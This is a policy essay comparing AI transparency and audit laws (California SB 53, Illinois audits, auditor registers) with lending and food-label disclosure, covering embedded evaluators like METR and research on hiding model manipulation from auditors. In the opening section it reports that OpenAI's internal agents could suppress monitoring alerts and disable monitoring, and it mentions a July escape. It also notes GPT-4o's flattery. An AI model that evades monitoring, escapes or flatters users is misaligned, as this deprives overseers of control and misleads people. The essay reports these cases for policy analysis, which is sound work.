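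Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI itself. According to Boone, Bonta pointed to the company's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The state can reasonably compare what a company promises with what it later admits. But a developer watching this case might conclude that it is safer to publish less, and investigators would learn less about the next incident. Truth in Lending reduces this problem by protecting a lender that finds its own mistake and promptly corrects the account. SB 53 has no similar protection for a developer that corrects a false statement.

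On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses under the same statute. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July escape until days after it happened. If so, a 15-day reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have started days late, because its start depends on how well the company monitors its own systems.

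Private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can count staff time it diverted to respond to the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement. They ask for an injunction, and the law would not let them collect damages.

### Audits under state law

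From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's requirements for safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These audits will happen even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas lawsuits usually begin after something has.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, which must state whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, and describe the developer's internal controls, the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and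 a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

The audit covers the company's procedures more than its models. If a framework promises 50 hours of expert testing, the auditor can count the hours in the records. But that count doesn't show whether 50 hours is enough to find a dangerous ability, so a company can pass the audit by faithfully following a weak plan.

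The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. After the Enron scandal, Congress responded to the same problem in accounting by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, while Illinois has no equivalent for AI auditors.

Penalties for false statements, missing reports or noncompliance with a framework are higher than in California, with maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue.

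| Law | Who can sue | What a violator may pay | Routine outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in Lending | Borrowers and federal agencies | Fixed damages, losses and legal fees; refunds after an examination | Government examiners, at supervised lenders |
| FTC Act, on advertising | The FTC | Often nothing at first; civil penalties for breaking an order | None |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
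| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Private auditor each year, from 2028 |

In September 2026, California chose to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations," bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable metrics and methods. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says that the agency must also convene working groups on standards, and that each chosen organization must report annually to the agency and the legislature.

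Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, though Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that the audits are compulsory. A developer could therefore decline an assessment, but a large customer or an insurer might insist on one.

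The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules.

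Illinois audits begin a year before California's register opens, so the first auditors will probably establish their methods before California has rules for them. Other states are also developing such systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third with a state-recognized framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

California came closest to the lending model in a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 1119. It requires independent child-safety audits and allows a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, to sue. A borrower, by contrast, can collect statutory damages without proving harm. According to WilmerHale, every other AI and privacy bill it reviewed from the session left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

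### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI's closest equivalent to bank examiners have access only by agreement with the company they examine. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

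OpenAI described a somewhat different arrangement the following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
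| Source of access | Law | Company's consent | Company's consent |
| Subject | What the regulator decides to examine | Broad, with employee-like access | What the agreement covers |
| Published findings | Usually confidential; enforcement orders are mostly public | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delay |
| Power to order changes | Their agency has it | None | None |

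Evaluators such as METR can publish more than bank examiners, whose reports generally stay secret. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued willingness to give it access. METR can embarrass the company but cannot order it to do anything. A public break between them would itself be informative, which gives the arrangement some protection.

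METR's review of one part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* shows what outside evaluators can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models acting on aims the company did not intend. METR's best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right. But METR based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training.

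METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. The FTC's substantiation rule requires a seller to have good evidence even for a claim that turns out to be true. SB 53 has no such rule for statements about catastrophic risk. It would penalize a false reassurance that was unreasonable. A correct reassurance based on thin evidence would be lawful, even though the same statement might be false for next year's model.

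METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the safeguards, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

### What an auditor can learn from documents

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, November 2026) shows that access to the finished model may not be enough either. When models predict something about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, many can be almost equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, so a company can choose the one that gives the answer it wants.

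Suppose a bank turns down an applicant, who complains, and the bank wants a respectable model that produces the same refusal. It could train many reasonable models and keep one that rejects this applicant, which Chou and colleagues call soft manipulation. Or it could use hard manipulation and edit the numbers inside a finished model to change that one decision.

An example with two applicants shows how hard manipulation works. Ana and Ben both have steady jobs, but Ben also has a car loan. The model adds a weight for the job and a weight for the car loan, so lowering the second weight reduces Ben's score without changing Ana's. Chou and colleagues prove that the same method works with many applicants if the model is flexible enough, which roughly means that it has at least as many adjustable weights as there are people whose scores must stay the same.

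Both methods were tested on four public data sets about credit, income and rearrest. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, and a manipulated model's score had to stay within 1 percent of the original's. Editing weights could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one.

Soft manipulation was weaker but still powerful. The researchers trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models for each data set and looked for models that were about as accurate as the reference model but gave a person the opposite decision. They found such a model for 12.8 percent of 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit and 38.4 percent of 563 criminal defendants. Adding tests of accuracy and fairness lowered those shares to 9.3 and 22.9 percent. A regulator that checks several measures therefore makes cheating harder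 but doesn't prevent it.

What an auditor can detect depends on what the company must hand over:

| What the auditor receives | Edited weights | Best of many models |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The ability to question the model as well | Missed | Missed |
| Training data and code as well | Found | Missed |
| A plan filed before training as well | Found | Found |

Reviewing a company's documents doesn't expose a false disclosure, because the company can describe an edit as "post-processing" and a search for a convenient answer as "model selection." Questioning the model doesn't either, because it gives the answers the company reported. An auditor with the data and code can detect an edit by retraining the model and comparing the result with the one in use. But if the company picked the most convenient of 2,400 honestly trained models, retraining that model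 produces a perfect match, so the auditor also needs to know about the other 2,399.

Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the company commits to a plan in advance. Drug trials work this way, partly so that a manufacturer cannot choose its measure of success after seeing the results. The researchers reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in areas such as insurance, hiring and credit scoring. All the areas called for some documentation, and most allowed officials or courts to request testing, data or code, but none required pre-registration. The review may have missed some rules because an AI model helped with the search, although people checked what it found.

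The experiments did not include language models, which Chou and colleagues warn may behave differently. The logic of the last column still applies to a developer that reports its best test score out of ten. An auditor who repeated the test on the released model could expose a lucky run, but not the nine weaker versions the developer had tested and dropped.

A developer could file its test plan with a regulator before testing, naming the version, the questions and the number of runs. It might still run the test secretly first and then register a plan it knows will succeed. An auditor could catch this only with computing records or information from an employee. For products that change constantly, Chou and colleagues prefer that companies keep dated versions for use in disputes.

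The access an auditor needs thus varies a great deal with the statement:

| Statement in a disclosure | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The model handles Polish | An ordinary account |
| It gets 96 percent of a defined set of billing questions right | Fresh questions of the same kind, the exact version and its settings |
| The score is the average of all runs | A plan filed in advance and the developer's logs |
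| The test questions did not appear in the training data | The training data |
| The developer followed its safety framework | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| The model is unlikely to deceive its developer | The model, internal records and probably better tests than anyone has now |

The billing claim is best suited to a private remedy like the one in Truth in Lending. A court could appoint someone to rerun the test, and a statute could set the damages owed to each customer who bought software with a false figure on the label. The water company may not need a statute, since it can write the 96 percent figure into its contract and sue if the software falls short. A household that receives a wrong bill has no contract with the developer, and suing over $14 would be as hard as it was in 1968.

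## How complete a disclosure should be

Fear of lawsuits made Truth in Lending forms longer. A borrower could sue over an item missing from the form but had little reason to sue over an unnecessary one, so cautious lenders added anything a court might later require. AI developers now publish safety documents of more than a hundred pages, and a prominent investor in AI companies has proposed a brief fact sheet instead.

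### How the loan forms grew

The Federal Reserve Board's detailed rules for Truth in Lending, known as Regulation Z, took effect in July 1969. Over the next decade the Board issued 65 official interpretations and about 1,500 staff letters to explain them, according to *Truth in Lending Simplification* (1980). Borrowers filed more than 14,000 cases, and others raised the same issues when lenders sued them. Keeler (1983), in *The Truth in Lending Simplification and Reform Act of 1980*, counts more than 13,000 cases, or 2 percent of all civil cases in federal court. Some courts invented new disclosure requirements, and a single interpretation by the Board could make thousands of printed forms obsolete.

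The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on Truth in Lending for the Year 1978* (1979) estimated that 85 percent of the state-chartered banks it supervised were not fully complying with Truth in Lending rules, mostly for technical reasons. At banks supervised by another agency, the share of examination reports with apparent violations rose from 36.2 to 81.6 percent in a year. The agencies attributed the increase to better-trained examiners, but rules that about four out of five banks break are probably too complicated.

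In a 1977 survey of 2,563 consumers, almost 60 percent told the Board's researchers that some of the information on the forms was not very useful. More than three-quarters named the rate as an important term. Payment size came next, then the finance charge in dollars, late-payment penalties and the treatment of early payoffs.

Reformers attributed the problem to "information overload," an idea that *Empirical and Behavioral Critiques of Mandatory Disclosure* (Edwards, 2005) traces to the social sciences. According to this theory, people given more information than they can absorb may ignore all of it, or use an arbitrary part of it and choose worse than they would have with less. Steven Permut of Yale presented the idea to a Senate committee in 1977, and Congress adopted it as a reason for reform.

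Consumer advocates thought nobody had reliably shown that the required disclosures were too long, and they blamed much of the clutter on wording that lenders added to protect themselves in a dispute. Later researchers also challenged the theory. The advocates' objection matters for reform because even if Congress shortens the list of required items, lenders can still surround them with their own text.

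### Meaningful disclosure in *Milhollin*

The leading decision on how much a lender must disclose is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Milhollin* (1980). Several people who had bought cars on credit sued over the front page of their contracts. The page disclosed that they could pay off the loan early and get back part of the finance charge, but not that an acceleration clause in the body of the contract let the lender demand the whole remaining debt if they missed a payment.

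Suppose a borrower takes out the $1,000 loan with 12 payments of $90 and stops paying after three months. The lender demands the other nine payments, or $810, which includes part of the finance charge for months that have not yet passed. Ford's contracts used the "sum of the digits" method to calculate refunds on early payoffs. The lender assigns 12 parts of the finance charge to the first month, 11 to the second and so on down to 1, for a total of 78 parts. After three months it has earned 33 of them, so it returns 45/78 of the $80 finance charge, or $46.15, and the borrower owes $763.85. A lender that gave no refund after a default would collect the full $810.

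Appeals courts disagreed about whether the form had to cover this. The Federal Reserve's staff thought a lender had to disclose its refund practice after a default only if that practice differed from the one for voluntary early payoffs, which the form already described.

The Supreme Court unanimously accepted the staff's view. "Meaningful disclosure does not mean more disclosure," Justice William Brennan wrote. He described it as a balance between completeness and the need to avoid information overload. Finding that balance was an empirical process that required research into consumer psychology and experience with credit, so agencies were better suited to it than courts. The Court repeated the passage in 1981, in another case involving Ford Motor Credit.

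In *Milhollin*, the Court decided who should settle how complete a disclosure must be and what kind of evidence they needed. The case is sometimes read as a ruling that shorter forms are better, but the Court would have deferred to the staff on a longer form too, unless their view was "demonstrably irrational."

The staff's rule is a useful way to shorten a document by leaving out a fact that the reader would correctly infer from one already there. The rule is hard to apply to AI reports because there is no standard test procedure. If one existed, a developer could name it and describe only where its own tests differed. Instead, a careful developer has to explain every test in full, which is partly why the STREAM checklist is so long.

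Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but worried about relying on a lender's practice instead of its contract. He thought borrowers who read the form believed it described their legal rights, and that a less responsible company might change its practice at the worst time for borrowers. Similarly, the water company might read a system card's description of how a developer monitors its model for abuse as a promise. California's rule that large developers must follow their safety frameworks only partly solves this, because it does not cover everything in a system card.

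### What Congress cut in 1980

President Carter signed the Truth in Lending Simplification and Reform Act on 31 March 1980, less than six weeks after *Milhollin*. The Federal Reserve Board (1981) then rewrote Regulation Z after receiving more than 1,000 comments on two drafts. Lenders had to follow the new rules from October 1982.

The Act reduced the number of required items and made lenders separate the most important ones from everything else. Lenders generally put them in a frame that became known as the "Federal Box," with a short explanation beside each. If a lender withheld a $20 fee from the $1,000 loan, the main figures would be:

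| Item | Explanation on the form | This loan |
|---|---|---|
| Annual percentage rate | The cost of the credit as a yearly rate | 18.3% |
| Finance charge | The dollar amount the credit will cost | $100 |
| Amount financed | The credit provided to the borrower or on the borrower's behalf | $980 |
| Total of payments | What the borrower will have paid after all scheduled payments | $1,080 |

The Board also had to publish model forms. A lender that used them properly was treated as complying with the Act in everything but the accuracy of its numbers, so it no longer had a reason to add items just in case. Changes to the forms would take effect only on 1 October each year, with at least six months' notice. Congress estimated that lenders could save $600 million in one year.

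Among other items, Congress cut the automatic breakdown of the amount financed. A lender could instead tell borrowers that they could get it by asking in writing. The borrower in the example, who applied for $1,000, would see $980 in the box and might not know why. Keeler reported that borrowers often responded to an explanation of the amount financed by asking what the loan amount was, and proposed adding that figure to the form.

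Keeler also criticized forms that gave the monthly payment without the money many mortgage lenders collect for taxes and insurance. A borrower could see $1,610 on the form and then owe $2,000 a month. The figure was accurate, but most people would take it for the whole payment. The forms also became shorter at an awkward time, when lenders had begun to offer many new kinds of adjustable mortgage. Rohner (1981) concluded that the new Act was no more likely to protect consumers than the old one, and that it added some complications.

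The reform quieted lenders' complaints, but by 2005 home buyers were again signing piles of documents, which Edwards attributes partly to state law and lenders' own requirements. Credit card companies had to put the main terms in a table when someone applied, but at that time they could give the same terms in ordinary text when the account opened, so a customer checking that the company had kept its offer had to search for the numbers.

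### Long system cards and a short label

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card in 2019 as a record of one or two pages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is about 120 pages long. Reading it at two minutes a page would take four hours, and someone choosing between two developers with cards of that length would need a full working day.

Length is less of a problem for specialists, who need the detail and can go straight to the section on cyberattacks or deception. But when a developer uses a system card as its SB 53 transparency report, the act does not specify where in the document the seven facts must appear. California could copy the 1980 box at almost no cost by requiring developers to put them together on the first page.

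Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wants a law that requires much less than a system card. Perault's *AI Model Facts* sets out the firm's proposal for a brief fact sheet that developers could link from their products or terms of service. Developers would publish it with each new model and update it when they learned something important had changed.

| Information | SB 53 transparency report | AI Model Facts |
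|---|---|---|
| Release date and languages | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions of use | Yes | Link to the terms of service |
| Intended uses and types of output | Yes | Not listed |
| Date when the model's training data ends | No | Yes |
| Location of the company's headquarters | No | Yes |
| Scores on ordinary benchmarks | No | Possibly, if the benchmarks are well established |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summary, from large developers only | Not listed |

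Perault mainly argues that the cost of complying with disclosure laws falls hardest on startups. These laws often punish mistakes, so a company must spend money to make sure every statement is accurate. A large company has lawyers for this, while a startup may not have a general counsel and could face different requirements in every state. If startups divert money from their products to paperwork, the largest companies benefit. Perault also argues that forecasts of future harm are too subjective for the government to require.

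Andreessen Horowitz stands to benefit from light rules for the companies it funds, so its claims about cost deserve some caution. But its basic point is sound, because the work of preparing a report does not shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. SB 53 already requires less of smaller developers, which weakens the case for replacing such laws with a short label, at least in California.

The proposed facts are also useful. A user who is told that a model's training data ends in April 2025 knows not to rely on its memory for the winner of a basketball final played that June. An outsider can easily check most of the facts.

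The proposed short label leaves room for some evaluation results, though critics can fairly object that it omits others. Perault accepts that lawmakers could perhaps require benchmark scores if the tests are standardized, uncontroversial and cheap for startups to run. Tests of deception or help with weapons would seldom meet these conditions, and the fact sheet lists no safety results. A test of billing errors would not qualify until many companies were already using one. The conditions therefore favor tests whose results developers already like to advertise.

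The proposal would also exempt companies that build on someone else's model, or limit their duties to facts they know. The water company buys its billing assistant from such a company. The fact sheet would describe the underlying model and might include nothing about the product. Perault also wants to let companies vary the format, which would make disclosures harder to compare. Truth in Lending made rates comparable by denying lenders that freedom.

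### What the nutrition label left out

Perault mentions another model for a short label, an "AI nutrition label" from the software company Twilio. The original nutrition panel has appeared on most packaged food in the United States since 1994, under a law passed in 1990. It is one of the best-known disclosures, and its history shows how an accurate panel can mislead shoppers.

The first Nutrition Facts label listed total fat and saturated fat but not trans fat, which also raises the risk of heart disease and was common in margarine. Suppose a tablespoon of butter had 7 grams of saturated fat, and a tablespoon of margarine had 2 grams of saturated fat and 3 of trans fat. The labels would show 7 grams of saturated fat for butter and 2 for margarine, but the totals for both harmful fats would be 7 and 5, so margarine's advantage would be much smaller than it looked. In 1994 a consumer group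 asked the FDA to change the label, and the agency required a line for trans fat starting in 2006.

Sugar had a similar history. The panel gave a single total for the natural sugar in a flavored yogurt's milk and the sugar the manufacturer added, and large manufacturers did not have to list added sugar separately until 2020.

A careful shopper in 2000 could still have found the trans fat, because the ingredient list would have included "partially hydrogenated" oil. The list was longer and harder to use than the nutrition panel, but it did not depend on regulators having already decided which fats mattered. An AI fact sheet would lack that protection unless a fuller document accompanied it. In early 2025, for example, a fact sheet probably would not have had a line for flattery, so only sample conversations or detailed test results could have revealed the problem with GPT-4o.

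A short panel also needs rules for rounding. Food companies may list less than half a gram of trans fat per serving as zero, so someone who eats five servings containing 0.4 grams each gets 2 grams from a product labeled as having none. An AI label that rounded a failure rate of one in 500 down to "0%" would be worse, since a company handling 100,000 conversations a month could expect 200 failures a month.

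### What current AI documents contain

A long disclosure can still be incomplete. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not prove that each company became more secretive. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers, which publish some of the longest safety documents, scored in the middle.

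The index covers topics such as training data and computing power, so a developer could raise its score considerably without telling the water company anything about errors. The score is better evidence of how open a developer is than of how well it informs buyers.

Smaller developers' model cards have different gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) combines 26 AI ethics guidelines with existing documentation formats to list 43 things a model's documentation should cover. It then checks ten Hugging Face cards against that list, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were popular in early 2025.

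All ten cards explained the data, the training or the test results, and six included some assessment of risks. None explained how the developer protected the model against outside threats or protected the privacy of people in the data, although 16 of the guidelines called for the first and 17 for the second. The sample is small, and the study counted a sentence on a subject the same as a page, so it is more useful for identifying missing subjects than for judging the quality of what developers wrote.

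A list of 43 items may be too long to help consumers. It is that long because it combines the priorities of all 26 guidelines. Truth in Lending forms grew in much the same way, as courts and regulators added requirements that each seemed reasonable alone. A developer that answered all 43 points might satisfy every expert and still bury the two or three facts that a particular buyer needs.

### What a developer may lawfully withhold

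SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the documents they publish. According to the text in AGORA, a redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and must keep the full text for five years.

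A notice of this kind addresses NTIA's old complaint that readers could not tell why a detail was missing from a model card. From "We removed two paragraphs about one laboratory step, for public safety," readers learn how much was removed, what it was about, and why. The five-year rule also lets an investigator compare the published version with the original.

The protection has two weak points. First, the developer alone decides whether a redaction is necessary, and SB 53 does not require it to send the full text to the state. A company could call an embarrassing test result a trade secret, and nobody outside would know unless the attorney general investigated. Second, the duty to explain applies only to redactions. Large developers report the four required matters as summaries, so a company can avoid explaining why it withheld information by leaving it out of the summary instead of blacking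 it out. The main limit on this is the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

#### Dangerous details

Public safety is the strongest reason for withholding information. Suppose testers find that a model can help a novice past the step where most attempts to grow a dangerous virus fail. If the developer publishes the step, the prompts and the model's answers, it gives attackers a guide. Yet health officials, other AI developers and laboratories that sell genetic material have good reason to know that the problem exists.

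Developers can often disclose a finding while withholding the method an attacker would need. For example, reporting that "the model outperformed most experts at this kind of laboratory work" lets the public judge the company's decision to release the model. But if anyone can download the model, even the finding can be dangerous, because attackers learn which model to use.

Computer security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in software. They usually tell the maker first and publish the details after allowing time for a repair, often 90 days. An AI developer could likewise fix its safeguards before publishing a prompt that gets past them. This method works less well for dangerous knowledge in a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall the copies. SB 53 does not require developers to restore redacted text after the danger has passed,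 so a prompt that stopped working years ago could remain secret.

The act suggests one sensible limit. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer would have trouble arguing that public safety required withholding such information from a report.

Giving the withheld details to a regulator also creates risks, since a government file on the most dangerous abilities of several companies' models would be a tempting target. For reports on internal use, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The regulator also needs staff who can understand the reports. A state emergency office may have few specialists in virology or machine learning, and if nobody there can evaluate a confidential report, it protects the public no better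 than a redacted one.

#### One test, three reports

A developer can provide both a full report and a short one by publishing several versions of the same findings. Suppose a developer gives its model 200 questions about handling viruses. The model answers 61 percent correctly, experts average 45 percent, and the model is especially strong on one dangerous step.

| Reader | What the developer provides | What it leaves out |
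|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The model did better than experts on this test; the public version has safeguards against such questions; an outside group checked the result | Scores and methods |
| Outside specialists | Both scores, the question format, the number of runs, the model version, and results with safeguards on and off | The questions and the dangerous step |
| Regulator or cleared evaluator | Everything, including the questions, the answers and any prompts that got past the safeguards | Nothing relevant to the risk |

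The 1980 rule on itemizing loans suggests another option for business customers. The water company does not need the virus questions, but it might want billing errors broken down by language. A developer could provide that breakdown on request, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, without publishing it.

Someone has to make sure that the short and full versions agree. A borrower can check the Federal Box against the contract, but only an insider or an evaluator with access like METR's can check a summary against a confidential report. A law could require an evaluator who has read the full version to state publicly whether the short one is a fair account. The evaluator could do this in one sentence without revealing anything confidential.

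## Whether people read and use disclosures

A summary of a safety report, even a fair one, does not help a buyer who never opens it. Researchers have studied for more than fifty years whether people notice, understand and act on the information that laws require, mostly in lending, food and health care. The question now affects AI policy too. In October 2026 the US government repealed a rule requiring model cards for medical software, partly because, it said, clinicians were not reading them.

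### What borrowers learned

Just before Truth in Lending took effect in July 1969, and again in 1970 and 1977, surveys for the Federal Reserve asked borrowers what rate they were paying.

| Survey | Installment borrowers aware of their APR | Bank-card holders aware of their APR |
|---|---|---|
| 1969, before the Act took effect | 15% | 27% |
| 1970 | 38% | 63% |
| 1977 | 55% | 71% |

The surveys counted people as "aware" if they could name a plausible rate, so someone paying 14.45 percent could answer 18 and still qualify. They also had no comparison group, because the Act applied everywhere at once. But awareness more than doubled in a little over a year, and the Act seems the most likely cause, since no other is obvious.

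George Day and William Brandt surveyed Californian households soon after the Truth in Lending Act took effect. They found that people knew more about rates and charges, but that this had little effect on how they shopped for credit or how much they used. Timing may be part of the reason, since borrowers who first see the APR when the papers are ready to sign have already done any shopping they are going to do.

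In 2007 James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the FTC, published an experiment with 819 recent mortgage customers. Some got the forms the law then required, and others got a prototype the researchers had designed. Everyone answered questions about hypothetical loans with the forms in front of them. About a fifth of those using the required forms could not find the APR. A third could not tell which of two loans cost less, half could not give the loan amount, and nearly nine in ten could not give the total up-front charges.

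Participants answered 61 percent of the questions correctly with the required forms and 80 percent with the prototype. Both forms described the same loans, so much of the failure came from the required form rather than the borrowers. Borrowers at a real closing probably do worse, because the participants had just been through the process of getting a mortgage and had no salesperson hurrying them.

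Disclosures can also do harm, even when they are accurate and seem useful. An earlier FTC experiment with about 500 recent borrowers disclosed the mortgage broker's fee in some loan offers. A sizeable share of the people who saw the fee chose the more expensive loan, apparently because they focused on the fee rather than the total cost.

Before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required new combined mortgage forms in 2015, it tested them on 858 consumers, who did about 29 percent better with them than with the old ones. None of the state AI laws requires anyone to test a transparency report on readers, though such a test would cost very little compared with the evaluations the report describes.

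### Restaurant grades and the illness figures

Restaurant grades are among the easiest disclosures to use. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more. Customers can see the grade at the door, while they can still choose to eat elsewhere.

Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose after Los Angeles restaurants began posting hygiene grade cards, and that customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell 1 percent at those with a C. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example for people who argue that disclosure can change an industry.

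In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the illness figures, using more years of hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found no good evidence that the grade cards had caused the 20 percent fall. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year, an outbreak raises them to 125, and the next year they return to 100. Admissions have fallen by 20 percent, and a grading system introduced in between would appear to have caused the fall. Ho and his colleagues found the same apparent improvement in other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading.

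The re-analysis challenged the health result, not the revenue figures, which are still evidence that diners look at the letter grades. The rise in scores is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector who knows that 89 points means a B has some reason to add a point. People read and act on the grades, but the effect on health is uncertain.

### The argument that mandated disclosure fails

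Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, made the most thorough case against mandatory disclosure laws in a 2011 article and a 2014 book. They argue that the method itself fails and that better drafting will not fix it.

A disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, sellers present them clearly, and buyers read them, understand them and use them to make better choices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that most of these steps usually fail. Many people cannot read or calculate well enough to use the forms. Many more would prefer not to study the decision at all, and will take a friend's advice or the offer in front of them.

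A single long form can overload people, but so can the total number of forms they receive. Each new disclosure competes for attention with those from banks, doctors, employers and websites. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user who read the privacy policy of every site they visited, once a year, would need about 200 hours. Each policy might take only ten minutes, which can seem reasonable to a legislature drafting one law, and the total burden is hard to see from that position.

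Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not accept simplification as the answer either. Choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment is complicated, and a short form hides some of that complexity without reducing it. They also argue that disclosure can take the place of a rule that would have protected people, because it is cheap, offends almost nobody and looks like action. Consumer activists on the other side of politics have made a similar complaint. According to Edwards, they accuse lenders of using meaningless disclosure rules to deflect pressure for interest-rate caps.

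Much of this argument describes buyers convincingly. But the FTC's mortgage results count against its blanket rejection of simpler forms, since people understood the same loans much better when the form was good. The argument's larger weakness is its assumption that the buyer must be the one who reads the disclosure.

### Disclosures that work on other readers

Economists' standard reply to the objection that few people read disclosures is that a few readers may be enough. Suppose a company sells billing software to 1,000 customers and earns $30 from each, or $30,000 in total. It could save $2 per customer by testing less, but the error rate on its label would rise and the customers who read labels would leave. If 100 customers read labels, testing less would leave the company with 900 customers at $32 each, or $28,800, so it is better off testing properly. If only 50 read them, it would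 earn $30,400 by testing less. In this example, readers protect everyone once they make up more than about 6 percent of customers.

Readers are often much rarer than that. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 people a month on the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those left it too quickly to have read much. The argument also depends on the seller being unable to tell readers from everyone else, but in business software it usually can. A hospital chain with its own lawyers and testers can negotiate a better contract for itself, which does nothing for the water company.

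Professionals are more likely than consumers to read and use disclosures. Few shareholders read annual reports, but analysts do, and share prices reflect what they find. Journalists and insurers could read AI disclosures on behalf of buyers.

Disclosure rules can also lead sellers to change a product before they publish anything about it. Richard Craswell, a law professor, replied to the critics that many disclosures should be judged by this effect, which tests of what buyers understand don't measure at all. In the best-known case, many food manufacturers reformulated their products before trans fat was added to the nutrition panel in 2006, because they didn't want to print a number for something newspapers had been calling dangerous. Even shoppers who never read the panel then ate less trans fat. A government study found that trans fat in the blood of white American adults fell by 58 percent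 between 2000 and 2009, though local bans and publicity caused some of that drop.

Disclosure leads a seller to improve a product only if the seller expects somebody to notice the disclosed number and finds it easier to improve the product than the number. Cigarette makers found it easier to drill holes in the filter, which lowered the tar readings from testing machines.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in a 2007 book to work out why some succeed and others fail. They describe a cycle in which people act differently because of the information, and the disclosing companies notice and change their own behavior. Policies tended to work when the information fit into people's existing routine for making a decision and was available when and where they made it. Fung, Graham and Weil rated corporate financial reporting, restaurant grades and reports of banks'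 mortgage lending highly. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did badly because people did not know what to do differently when the alert level rose.

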